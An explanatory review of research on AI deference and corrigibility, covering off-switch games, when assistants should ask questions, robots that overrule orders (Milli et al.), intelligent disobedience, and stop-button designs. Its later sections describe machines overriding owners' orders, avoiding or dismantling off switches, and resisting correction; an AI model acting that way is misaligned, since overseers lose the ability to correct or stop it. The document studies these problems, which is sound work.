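The gain from waiting can't be negative. max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as the average of either. If the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U, the gain is strictly above zero. This is the paper's main theorem, and it holds even for a robot that is nearly certain its plan is good. The theorem assumes the person is rational, and with fallible people the robot may do better by not waiting.

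Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes the hotel instead, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, with an average value of 30, and a 40% chance that she refuses, which is worth 0. Deferring to her is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking. The gain comes from the 40% chance of avoiding a booking that would lose 20 on average.

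Neth then makes Rob more confident, with possible values from −10 to 90. Booking outright is now worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the gain from deferring has dropped to 0.5.

The two ranges are equally wide, so Rob is equally uncertain about the size of Alice's benefit in both cases. But the gain from asking is one-sixteenth as large in the second case because her answer is much less likely to change what he does. Asking carries no penalty in the game. If it lowered Alice's payoff by 1 unit, Rob should ask in the first case and book without asking in the second.

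The theorem is closely related to a more general result on the *value of information*. Neth explains that I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, if the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain to update its probabilities correctly on whatever it learns. When information isn't free, the natural rule is to seek it when the expected improvement outweighs the burden of getting it.

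Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot with more uncertainty about a person's preferences than the evidence supported. It was more likely to defer but produced less value for the person. Value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched what it had learned, and the loss from excess uncertainty grew with the number of actions available to it. The researchers conclude that a robot with too much uncertainty is ineffective, though one with too little is hard to correct.

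### Age and sparsity in one formula

Suppose the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the gain from waiting for this case, and for a rational person their result simplifies to

gain = σ φ(m/σ) − |m| Φ(−|m|/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The term Φ(−|m|/σ) is the chance that U has the opposite sign from the robot's best guess, so it is also the chance that the person would overrule the robot. The whole expression equals that chance multiplied by the average size of the error that she would prevent.

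Sparse and old information both enter through σ. The following illustration uses made-up numbers and comes from none of the papers above. Take

σ² = 1 / (1/s₀² + n/s²) + q × t

The robot's doubt before it has heard anything is s₀, and s is how much a single judgement scatters around the owner's real preference. The number of past judgements about similar cases is n, so the first part shrinks as judgements accumulate. The second part represents preference drift: t is the number of days since the last judgement, and q is the variance that each day adds. (The formula treats all n judgements as if she had given them on the same day, and assumes that her preferences wander gradually in no particular direction.)

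Let U be the number of minutes the owner gains if the robot clears some paper instead of leaving it. With s₀ = 2 minutes and s = 1.8 minutes, twelve judgements reduce σ to about 0.5 minutes. Let q be 0.05 per day, so that after 20 days drift alone adds a standard deviation of 1 minute. A question takes 0.1 minutes, or six seconds, of the owner's attention.

If the expected benefit of clearing is 1 minute, the gain from asking on the first day is 0.004 minutes, about a quarter of a second. Asking is clearly not worth six seconds. The gain grows as the record ages and reaches 0.1 when σ is about 1.07, which takes 18 days. If the expected benefit is 3 minutes, σ has to reach about 2.28, and that takes 99 days. A more expensive question postpones the date much further:

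| Expected benefit of clearing | Cost of a question | Asking pays after about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.1 minutes | 18 days |
| 3 minutes | 0.1 minutes | 99 days |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 257 days |
| 3 minutes | 1 minute | 592 days |

No single confidence threshold would reproduce these dates. The 1-minute robot starts to ask when it still estimates an 83% chance that the owner wants the paper cleared. The 3-minute robot starts at 91%, because its possible errors are larger by then.

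Having many old answers helps surprisingly little here. If the robot had started with an unlimited number of judgements instead of twelve, it would have known the owner's preference exactly on the first day. With an expected benefit of 1 minute, it would still have had to ask after 23 days, only five days later than with twelve judgements.

Sparse data also raises the gain from asking, but not always enough to justify the interruption. With no judgements and an expected benefit of 1 minute, the gain is 0.40 minutes, and the robot should ask. Three fresh judgements bring the gain below 0.1 minutes if the expected benefit stays the same. But if the robot has good general reasons to expect a benefit of 3 minutes, the gain is only 0.06 minutes even with no judgements, and it should clear the paper without asking.

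The formula gives the wrong gain if the robot puts in the wrong value of n or q. With the handwritten notes, the robot sets n to 12 if it counts the twelve judgements about flyers as judgements about handwriting, but to 0 if it recognises that handwriting is new. At an expected benefit of 1 minute and with fresh data, the gain differs by a factor of about ninety between these two values.

### What becomes of the strong rule

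On this view, the age of the data and the number of past judgements matter only because they affect the chance that an answer would change the decision, weighted by what is at stake if it does. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) takes much the same position on software agents built on language models. It argues that the useful quantity is whether stepping in now would change the outcome, which the probability of failure doesn't measure.

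The strong rule is therefore right in some cases and wrong in others. In the made-up example, a six-second question at the desk is easily worth asking when the record is eight months old. Asking gains 0.95 minutes if the expected benefit of clearing is 1 minute, and 0.38 minutes if it is 3. If the expected benefit is above about 5.3 minutes, the robot should go ahead without asking, even with a record that old.

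The rule also misses cases where asking is worthwhile even though the information is plentiful and recent. Suppose twelve fresh judgements leave σ at 0.5 but put the expected benefit at exactly zero, because the owner's answers were mixed. Asking then gains 0.2 minutes, twice the time lost to the question. The strong rule would not call for deferring here, because the record is neither old nor sparse.

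Whether a question is worth asking also depends on when the robot asks it. If interrupting the owner's call takes a full minute of her time, neither of the eight-month gains justifies asking. The robot can leave the pile, tidy something else, and ask after the call, when the question takes six seconds again and is worth asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats asking in the middle of a task as a value-of-information problem, and cites earlier experiments by Adamczyk and Bailey in which the moment of an interruption affected how well people did their tasks. Assuming that every question takes the same amount of time ignores this effect, as well as queues, where several machines need one person's attention.

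Calculating the benefit for only one pile undervalues an answer the robot can reuse. On the first day, with an expected benefit of 1 minute, a question gains only 0.004 minutes per pile. But if the answer settled the matter for 24 similar piles, the question would be worth asking. The greedy system in the *PEARL* simulation also undervalued reusable answers.

### Trying it with language models

A household robot could use a formula because it had a single number to learn. A person who tells a software agent to book a flight to London leaves out the budget, the departure time and how many stops are acceptable, and the agent has to decide which of these are worth a question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model do the calculation as follows:

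1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It works out which action has the highest expected value under those probabilities.
2. It writes a few candidate questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is, imagines hearing it, revises its probabilities and finds the best action again.
4. The value of the question is the average value of these revised decisions minus the value of acting now. The model subtracts the cost of asking.
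5. It asks the question with the highest net value. If none is above zero, it acts.

Dong and colleagues compared this method with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. To vary the stakes, one test combined an animal guessing game worth 1 point with medical diagnosis worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, their method reached a utility of 14.14, against 11.49 for the best threshold. Across all tasks and penalties, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Part of its advantage is convenience, because a threshold must be retuned for each task and penalty.

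The method estimates the value of only one question at a time, so it can miss two questions that are valuable only if both are answered. It also relies on the model's own probabilities at every step.

A larger test gave a much less encouraging result. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) ran eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question counted as at least 1 unit of attention, with up to 1 more each for being hard to read and for being avoidable, for instance because the user had already answered it. A language model scored both additions. When people compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, they agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which conversation took more effort.

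The main results, each on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

| Method | Task reward | Attention cost | Judged value of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on questions | 49.4 | 29.5 | 63.5 |
| Value-of-information gate | 47.4 | 30.7 | 58.6 |
| Budget of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 | 69.4 |
| Budget plus a review against earlier answers | 43.9 | 12.0 | 71.7 |

The gate, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from Dong and colleagues' method, did not reduce the demand on people's attention, and its questions were worse. A plain cap on the number of questions reduced that demand by more than half but also lowered the reward by about a tenth.

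This counts against the gate more than against the principle. The gate compared a question's *information gain* about the user's needs with a threshold. Information gain measures how much the agent would learn, while the value of information measures how much the answer would improve the agent's action. A detail that reduces uncertainty but doesn't affect the purchase has high information gain and no value. But the experiment does show how easily the calculation goes wrong in practice, and a designer who doubts the model's probabilities may prefer a budget.

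Even with a budget, attention still has to be weighed against reward. Whether saving attention justifies losing 4.7 points of reward depends on how much a user values her time. Zhang and colleagues say that this differs between users and isn't known in advance, so they report reward and attention separately, along with the exchange rate between them at which a user would be indifferent between two policies.

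### When the worst case is rare

The most serious objection is that when a possible loss is rare and enormous, the expected gain from asking can depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody can estimate.

Suppose clearing a pile normally saves the owner 3 minutes, but with probability p the pile contains something irreplaceable, and losing it would be as bad for her as losing 600 minutes. If p is small enough that clearing still looks worthwhile, asking first saves her an average of 600 × p minutes, minus the time the question takes. A question that takes 0.1 minutes is therefore worth asking only if p is above 1 in 6,000, so the robot should ask at 1 in 1,000 but recycle the pile without asking at 1 in 10,000. The robot can't tell from its record which of these risks it faces. Twelve piles cleared without a loss are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a risk as high as 22% per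 pile. The robot would have to clear about 18,000 piles without a loss to rule out a risk above 1 in 6,000.

Assuming a bell curve makes this worse because it produces a confident estimate. With a mean of 3 minutes and a standard deviation of 3.5, a loss of 600 minutes is about 170 standard deviations from the mean, so the formula treats it as impossible. Lin and colleagues add that software agents' errors often come early, are made with high confidence, and can't be reversed. An agent that is confidently wrong calculates that asking a question has almost no value, even though it needs the answer.

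Defenders of the view can reply by setting a limit on losses. The robot needs permission for any action that could cause a loss above the limit, however unlikely that loss looks. For other actions, it weighs the benefit of asking against the interruption as usual. Above the limit, the robot has to estimate how bad a loss could be instead of how likely it is, which is often easier. For example, it doesn't have to estimate how often piles contain a manuscript if it has evidence that some do.

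Neth points out that agents whose decision rule gives extra weight to worst cases will sometimes refuse free information because it might mislead them. A designer who builds in this caution by making the whole robot averse to bad outcomes could therefore make it less willing to ask. A fixed list of actions that need permission avoids this, since the robot can still maximise expected value over everything else.

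Another reply is to ask before any irreversible act. This is the strong rule applied to far fewer cases, chosen by what the action does instead of how familiar the situation is. It also lets the robot ask later. Putting the notes in the recycling bin is reversible until the bin is collected, so the robot could do that during the call and ask before collection. It could also put them in a drawer. If that was a mistake, the owner would spend a minute searching, so a question might not be worth her time at all.

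For either reply to work, the robot has to predict the consequences of its actions, and there is little evidence on how well machines do this. Chen and colleagues examined 64 benchmarks for software agents and robots and found that only 5 explicitly tested whether the system could anticipate an action's effects before taking it. A robot that doesn't know when the rubbish goes out, or that a bin bag is hard to search, would classify recycling as reversible and not ask. Designers can avoid some of these failures by writing the list themselves and including the bin.

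## The case for acting on the machine's own estimate

Suppose the robot asks about the pile, and the owner, still on her call, says "leave it" without looking up. Under both previous views, the robot should follow that answer. But she may have misheard, or thought the robot meant her coffee cup. Supporters of acting on the machine's own estimate treat an order as evidence of what a person wants, and think the machine should weigh it against everything else it knows about her.

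### An order as evidence

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives a mathematical version of this view. In its model, a person orders an action at each step, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. An action's reward is the weighted sum θ · φ, where φ lists the action's features and the weights θ describe the person's preferences. Both want to maximize this reward, but only the person knows θ, so the robot has to infer it from her orders, some of which may be mistakes. Most of the analysis treats the steps as independent of each other.

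The person is *noisily rational*, meaning that she orders better actions more often than worse ones. The chance that she orders an action is proportional to exp(value of the action / β). When β is near zero, she almost always orders the best action, and when β is very large, she orders almost at random. With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the scores divided by β, so the robot can treat each order as one more comparison in its record.

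Milli and colleagues define two quantities. *Obedience* is the probability that the robot follows the order. The *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward the robot expects to earn over following the order:

Δ = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action]

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of exactly zero, so a positive advantage requires some disobedience.

In an invented example, clearing a pile is either 3 minutes better or 3 minutes worse for the owner than leaving it, and β is 2, so she gives the right order about 82% of the time. If the robot is 80% confident that she wants the pile cleared and she says "leave it", its confidence falls to 47% and it obeys. If it starts at 85%, its confidence falls only to 56%, and it clears the pile against her order. When the stakes are equal, the robot obeys an order that contradicts its initial estimate only if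 that estimate is less reliable than her orders. Learning to defer compares the same two accuracies, but here the robot may overrule the owner after hearing her answer.

Always obeying her would lose 3 minutes on 18% of piles, an average of about 33 seconds per pile. A robot that knew her preferences exactly would avoid that loss.

The main theorem is that the best possible robot is blindly obedient if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she never errs, the robot can rule out every set of weights under which one of her orders was a mistake. Her latest order is the best action under all the remaining weights, so the robot follows it. If she does err, the robot does best by choosing the best action for the average of the weights it still considers possible. Its expected reward is then never lower than an obedient robot's.

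Milli and colleagues also simulated a robot choosing among 10 actions with 10 features, for a person with β = 2. The robot used the weights that best fitted her orders so far. Its advantage over an obedient robot rose with the number of orders and then levelled off at the maximum, while its obedience fell until it followed her only when her order was the best one. When the person made more errors, the robot's eventual advantage was larger, but it took longer to reach because her orders were noisier evidence.

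### When the model leaves something out

In those results, the robot's list contains exactly the features the person cares about. Milli and colleagues repeated the simulation with features missing from the list and with irrelevant ones added. With missing features, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and its advantage could become negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a blindly obedient robot. With extra features, it obeyed more than it would have with the correct list and still eventually reached the maximum advantage.

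The desk example shows why, though the calculation is not from the paper. The robot has its twelve comparisons of desks with and without flyers and the narrower of the engineer's two priors. The owner tells it to leave handwritten sheets, and each order counts as one more comparison. If handwriting is one of the robot's features, it can attribute her order to a dislike of losing handwritten pages. It overrules her the first two times and obeys from the third. If handwriting is not one of its features, the robot sees twelve choices to clear loose paper and one to leave it, so it treats her order as a mistake. She would have to say "leave it" thirteen times before it obeyed, and by then it would also be leaving the flyers.

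The prior causes the first two refusals. Without it, the robot would use the weights that best fit her orders, and with handwriting on its list it would obey the first "leave it". Milli and colleagues prove a related result for a robot that has received only one order. A best-fit robot follows that order if some possible preferences would make it the best choice and the weights are allowed to be large enough, but a robot that averages over its beliefs might not. A wrong value for β also doesn't change the best-fit robot's behavior, though it can change the theoretically optimal robot's.

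They use this to propose a test for missing features. For an initial period, the robot obeys every order. It also fits weights to each order separately and checks whether those weights would have led it to choose the action she ordered. If they often wouldn't have, its features probably can't express what she cares about, and it stays obedient. In simulation, a robot that obeyed its first ten orders and then applied this test did better than the plain best-fit robot when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The test wouldn't help at the desk, because the only options are clearing and leaving, and some weight on loose paper explains either order.

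Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow. For now, they advise designers to "err on the side of obedience" and to give models of people too many features rather than too few, because today's models are almost certainly wrong somewhere.

### People who might press the wrong button

If the person is rational, the robot in the off-switch game never loses by proposing an action and waiting. For people who aren't rational, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving well, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

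For a belief shaped like a bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation σ, they derive

gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′] − |m| × P(correction)

Here π is the chance that the person lets the action go ahead, and π′ is how fast that chance rises with the action's value. P(correction) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her overrides depend on the action's value. The second is the loss it would expect if they were random.

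If she is noisily rational, the condition for a positive gain simplifies to

σ² > 2 × β × |m|

A robot should wait for a person's approval if its uncertainty is large compared with her error rate and the benefit it expects from acting. The same condition determines whether it should obey a "no" she has already given, because waiting is useful only if the robot would respect her veto. A self-driving car should therefore keep driving when a toddler tells it to stop, because the toddler's error rate is very high and the car's uncertainty is small.

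Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the bell curve and allow any belief and any pattern of human error. They need only five numbers: the probability p that the action is good, its average gain G when it is good, its average loss L when it is bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case, r_good and r_bad. Acting at once beats waiting when

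p × (1 − r_good) × G > (1 − p) × r_bad × L

The left side is the benefit lost when she stops good actions, and the right side is the harm avoided when she stops bad ones.

Rob, the AI assistant, can book a hotel for Alice or ask her first. If Alice is equally likely to approve a bad hotel or reject a good one, then with the original odds Rob should book without asking only if she is wrong more than 31% of the time. In the version where Rob is more confident, that threshold falls to 1.2%.

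The effect of waiting also depends on the kind of error Alice makes. If she approves everything without reading it, both sides of the inequality are zero, and Rob gains and loses nothing by waiting. If she refuses everything because she is busy, waiting loses the whole expected benefit of a good plan. How often real people make either error is an empirical question, but Rob also has to estimate it, and a robot that underestimates its owner's judgment will bypass her too readily.

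### When each side sees something different

Even a person who never errs can lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study a game in which the machine and the person each see only part of the situation. In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code, which is either legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

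| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her decision, she learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2, so she agrees. The average payoff across both versions is 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code at once and waiting only when the code is modern. Running legacy code on either system contributes (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 to the average. When the assistant waits, the person knows the code must be modern, so she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, which contributes 5/4 = 1.25, for a total of 1.75. This is the best the two can do without talking, even though the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time and sometimes runs code she would have stopped.

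If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can safely make all the decisions. When neither side knows that much, giving the person more information can reduce deference. In a variant with three system versions, letting her see the full version number instead of only its first digit raises the best average from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant defers to her less often.

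Garber and colleagues don't think this justifies machines in avoiding being switched off. If the game's payoffs leave out some of what the person cares about, the policy with the highest score may be bad for her. The researchers also assume a single round in which asking questions doesn't reduce the payoff, and they leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

At the desk, the robot can see the handwriting and the sticky notes, while the owner knows what she wants and what she is working on. The robot could give her most of the information she lacks by showing her a photograph of the pile, but this would interrupt her.

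### Machines that may refuse

A driver and the car's software, or a blind person and a guide dog, also have different information. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine that always obeys is sometimes unsafe. Their examples include a robot guide dog that refuses to cross on a green light because a driver is running the red, and a nurse robot that ignores a request for water because another patient shows signs of cardiac arrest.

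They attach two conditions to a refusal. The machine must give reasons that justify it, and in some cases the user must be able to override it by showing that she has the authority and accepting liability for the result. The user can overrule objections that an order is illegal, unethical or dangerous to herself. She can't overrule an objection that it endangers bystanders, who haven't agreed to the risk. If the machine objects that the order would damage it or disrupt its schedule, she can insist only in an emergency. (The paper is not quite consistent about danger to the user, since it also says that the guide dog's owner should have no choice when obeying would lead to serious harm.)

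None of these grounds is a mere difference between the user's order and the machine's estimate of her preferences. The closest example is a robot that refuses to bring beer to an alcoholic, but the objection is ethical and the user can override it. The proposal therefore gives little support to a robot that throws away the notes after its owner has said "leave it".

Refusing to act is also different from doing something the person has forbidden. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a handler who proposes moves and a guide dog that can obey or block them. The handler knows which moves reach the goal, but only the dog can tell which of the other moves are harmful. The dog's best policy is to block the harmful moves and obey all others, and it doesn't need any reward for reaching the goal. But it can't substitute a move of its own. When it blocks a move, both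 stay where they were and the handler can propose another.

If the desk robot refuses an order to bin the notes, they stay on the desk and the owner can repeat the order, but if it bins them against her order, she may lose them. Milli and colleagues' robot can do either, since it may replace any order with its own choice.

Blocking can leave the dog and handler in what Hornig and Mirsky call a "safety trap", a set of situations from which no safe move leads to the goal. The dog can then keep the handler safe indefinitely without ever reaching the goal. Their analysis assumes that the dog is never wrong about what is harmful and that the surroundings don't change, and they say that neither assumption holds for real guide robots.

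A machine can often avoid the choice between obeying and refusing. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes an earlier model by Mirsky and Stone in which the machine infers the plan behind an order and checks it against standing goals such as the handler's safety. If they conflict, the machine can ask for clarification or propose an alternative, and it overrides the order only as a last resort. For example, a guide robot could suggest another route several turns before an unsafe crossing. At the desk, the robot could ask "these are handwritten, shall I still leave them?", though this would again interrupt the person.

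### What old and sparse records do to the argument

A robot that acts on its own estimate has an advantage over an obedient one because of what it has learned about its owner's preferences. The case for overruling the owner is therefore weakest when that information is sparse or old, which is when the strong rule applies.

The made-up figures from the previous section illustrate the condition σ² > 2 × β × |m|, under which the robot should obey its owner. Let β be 1 minute, so that she gives the wrong order 27% of the time when 1 minute is at stake. If the robot has twelve fresh judgements and expects a benefit of 1 minute from clearing the pile, it should overrule a "leave it", but after about 35 days of drift it should obey her. If it expects a benefit of 3 minutes, it should start to obey her after about 115 days. With an eight-month-old record, it should obey her unless it expects a benefit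 of more than about 6 minutes.

Sparse data has a similar but less reliable effect. If the robot has no judgements about similar piles, it has to estimate the benefit from its general assumptions. It should obey her if it estimates 1 minute, but overrule her if it estimates 3.

These calculations include drift. Milli and colleagues' model assumes that the person's preferences never change, so the robot has no reason to trust recent orders more than old ones. If she has told it to clear flyers 500 times and then starts collecting them, a best-fit robot that models only her preference about loose paper would treat her new orders as mistakes until she had given 501 of them. Giving old orders less weight, as Son and colleagues propose, would reduce that number considerably. An initial period of obedience wouldn't help, because it would have ended long before she changed her mind.

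A larger difference between the model and the desk case is that Milli and colleagues give the robot an order at every step, without any effort from the person, so a cautious robot always has something to obey. In the desk case, the owner is on her call and hasn't said anything about the pile. Supporters can reply that she bought the robot so that she wouldn't have to give an order for every scrap of paper, and for flyers that is a good reason to act on the estimate. For the notes, the estimate is 85% in favour of recycling, and advice to err on the side of obedience doesn't change what the robot does with them, because she has given no order to obey.

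## The case for a power to stop that does not depend on uncertainty

Suppose the owner sees the robot carrying her notes to the recycling bin and shouts "stop". A robot that acts on its own estimate of her preferences treats the shout as evidence, and carries on if it still predicts that recycling will save her enough time. She can't see that estimate, and it may be badly wrong. Some AI safety researchers therefore think that her power to stop the robot shouldn't depend on how uncertain the robot is.

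Much of their vocabulary comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). *Corrigibility* defines a corrigible machine as one that tolerates attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate the people responsible for it, repairs a broken stop button or at least reports it, and makes sure that people can stop any new system it builds.

An agent that maximises some goal has a reason to resist all this, because it will usually achieve less of that goal if someone changes the goal or turns the agent off. Soares and colleagues note that it is easy to program a simple machine to stop at the press of a button. It becomes difficult when the machine is capable enough to disable the button, talk people out of pressing it, or build a helper without one. The desk robot probably isn't that capable, so parts of this argument apply more to future machines than to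 household ones.

They also doubted that uncertainty would help. In their example, programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by showing it that they are dissatisfied. The machine has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### Fully updated deference

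Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the paper, later turned this doubt into a more general argument. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* begins with a machine that has three theories of its true goal and believes that people know which is right. No single outcome is close to the best under all three theories.

The desk can serve as an example, with invented scores out of 10. The robot thinks the owner wants her papers recycled, filed in a drawer, or spread out where she can read them. It starts recycling, sees her reach for the off switch, and concludes that recycling is wrong. It now gives the other two theories a probability of one half each:

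| Robot's option | Score if she wants filing | Score if she wants them spread out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| File everything | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Spread everything out | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Do half of each | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Let her switch it off and sort the papers herself | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Avoid the switch, watch her for a day, then do what she wants | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the robot has only the first four options, it lets her switch it off. In general, a machine with two theories left does so when

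½ U₂(u) + ½ U₃(u) < ½ U₂(v₂) + ½ U₃(v₃)

where U₂ and U₃ are the two possible goals, u is the best outcome the machine can reach without knowing which is right, and v₂ and v₃ are what people would achieve in each case. The robot may be better at tidying than the owner and still defer, because she knows what to aim for.

The last option removes her advantage, because the robot can learn what she wants by watching her and then do it better than she would. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn, correction has no further value to it. If it can predict this, it has a reason to avoid the off switch now, while it is still uncertain.

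This would do no harm if the robot's theories included the right one, since the owner would get 9 points instead of 7. But suppose she wants the sheets left in their present order. Watching her then only helps the robot choose between filing them and spreading them out. Both would ruin the order, yet the robot still expects to score 9. It also has a reason to resist a programmer who tries to add the missing theory, because by its present scoring the change can only make things worse.

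If designers built a machine that believed it couldn't learn its goal by watching people, it would have no reason to defer to them, according to Arbital. The machine deferred only because it thought people were acting on the right goal, and in that case their behaviour is evidence about the goal. Doubt that no evidence can reduce doesn't give the machine a reason to defer either, because it maximises the average of its remaining theories about its goal, just as it would if that average were its known goal.

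### When the model itself is wrong

The theorem that an uncertain robot never loses by waiting for a rational person assumes that the robot's model is sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can remove the incentive to obey. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.)

A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error and the machine calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then scores the risky action at 2 or 54, both above 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it about θ. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and losing 50 points in those cases takes 2.5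 off the average. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, because no result is better than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person tells the machine.

An off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it. The faulty machine is uncertain about θ, as it should be, but it treats the formula as certain, and the mistake is in the formula.

If the programmers hard-code the machine to stop on command, the person can ask for the safe action and order a stop if the machine starts the risky one. She gets 1 from a sound machine and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty machine will take a route on which the switch doesn't work if it can, which makes the average negative again. Carey concludes that the stop should be a small module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the program contains serious errors. The machine should also have no incentive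 to remove it.

Carey also finds a gap in Milli and colleagues' test for missing features, in which a robot obeys at first and checks whether its model could have predicted the orders. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same, and always performs the bad one when acting by itself. Its predictions look perfect, so it passes the test, stops obeying and keeps doing the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, the robot could ignore every later order to shut down.

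### Two reasons why a sound machine may not defer

Neth argues that an uncertain machine may fail to defer even without a bug, and gives two reasons.

First, the machine may not value learning. Good's theorem about free information applies only to an agent that is certain it will update its probabilities correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a machine that knows it could malfunction should allow for the chance that it will update wrongly. Such a machine can rationally refuse free information, including information about what people want.

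The second is that a person's answer may be misleading. Alice might lie, deceive herself or be hard to hear. In the version of the hotel example where Rob is more confident, booking without asking is worth 40. If Alice's answers mislead 2% of the time, letting her decide is worth 39.68, so Rob books. Rob would lose nothing by listening to her first, but it would book whatever she said. So a machine can value information about a person without letting her control what it does.

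A confident enough Rob behaves this way for any error rate above zero, and its confidence depends on the prior its designers chose. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly. Neth points out that they must instead specify a good prior over those preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) answer criticisms of this kind in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They argue that approximate updating is still better than ignoring uncertainty, and that people have no incentive to lie to a machine built to serve them. Both points are reasonable, but they don't restore the guarantee, because an honest person can still make mistakes.

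### Making the machine indifferent

One alternative is to make the machine indifferent to being stopped. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator unless its designers can make it indifferent to being destroyed.

Soares and colleagues analyse a version of this for a stop button. They want a machine that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't prevent the press, doesn't cause it, builds only helpers that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its ordinary goal. The machine maximises its ordinary goal, U_N, unless someone presses the button. After a press it maximises U_S, which rewards shutting down, plus a compensation

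f = E[U_N if nobody presses] − E[U_S if someone presses]

If the machine expects 9 points from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, f adds 7 points to shutting down, so it expects 9 either way. It therefore won't give up any of its ordinary goal to make a press more or less likely. After a press it can no longer change f, so it does best by shutting down.

The machine also has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machinery obey the stop button would take slightly more work. The machine won't do that work, however dangerous the result, because f rises to cover any loss after a press. Carey adds that the machine will take the button apart if it can reuse the parts for some small benefit.

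The compensation can even give the machine an incentive to press its own button. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a machine gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5. It could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, when the machine gets 10, and the compensation would raise its score on tails to match, so it builds the arm. The researchers think a different way of calculating the expectation might solve this problem, but they consider the failure to preserve the button harder to fix.

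### Ranking the stop above everything else

A designer could instead give the machine a large bonus for obeying a stop. Benavoli and colleagues show that no fixed bonus is enough, because the bonus has to be larger than anything the machine could gain by disobeying, and that gain grows with the number of tasks it has left. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every obedient option would then have the same infinite value and the machine couldn't choose between tasks.

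Their solution is a *lexicographic* ranking, which works like alphabetical order. The machine first compares its options by whether they comply with the stop instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. Such preferences are *non-Archimedean*, which means no amount of the lower good can outweigh the higher one. The desk robot would put obeying "stop" ahead of any number of tidy desks, however confident it was about the papers.

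*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if an agent maximises one total score and may be able to switch itself off or rewrite its own reward, no choice of score meets all five conditions for a stop button in every such environment. The paper proposes a similar design, with separate scores and the safety ones ranked first.

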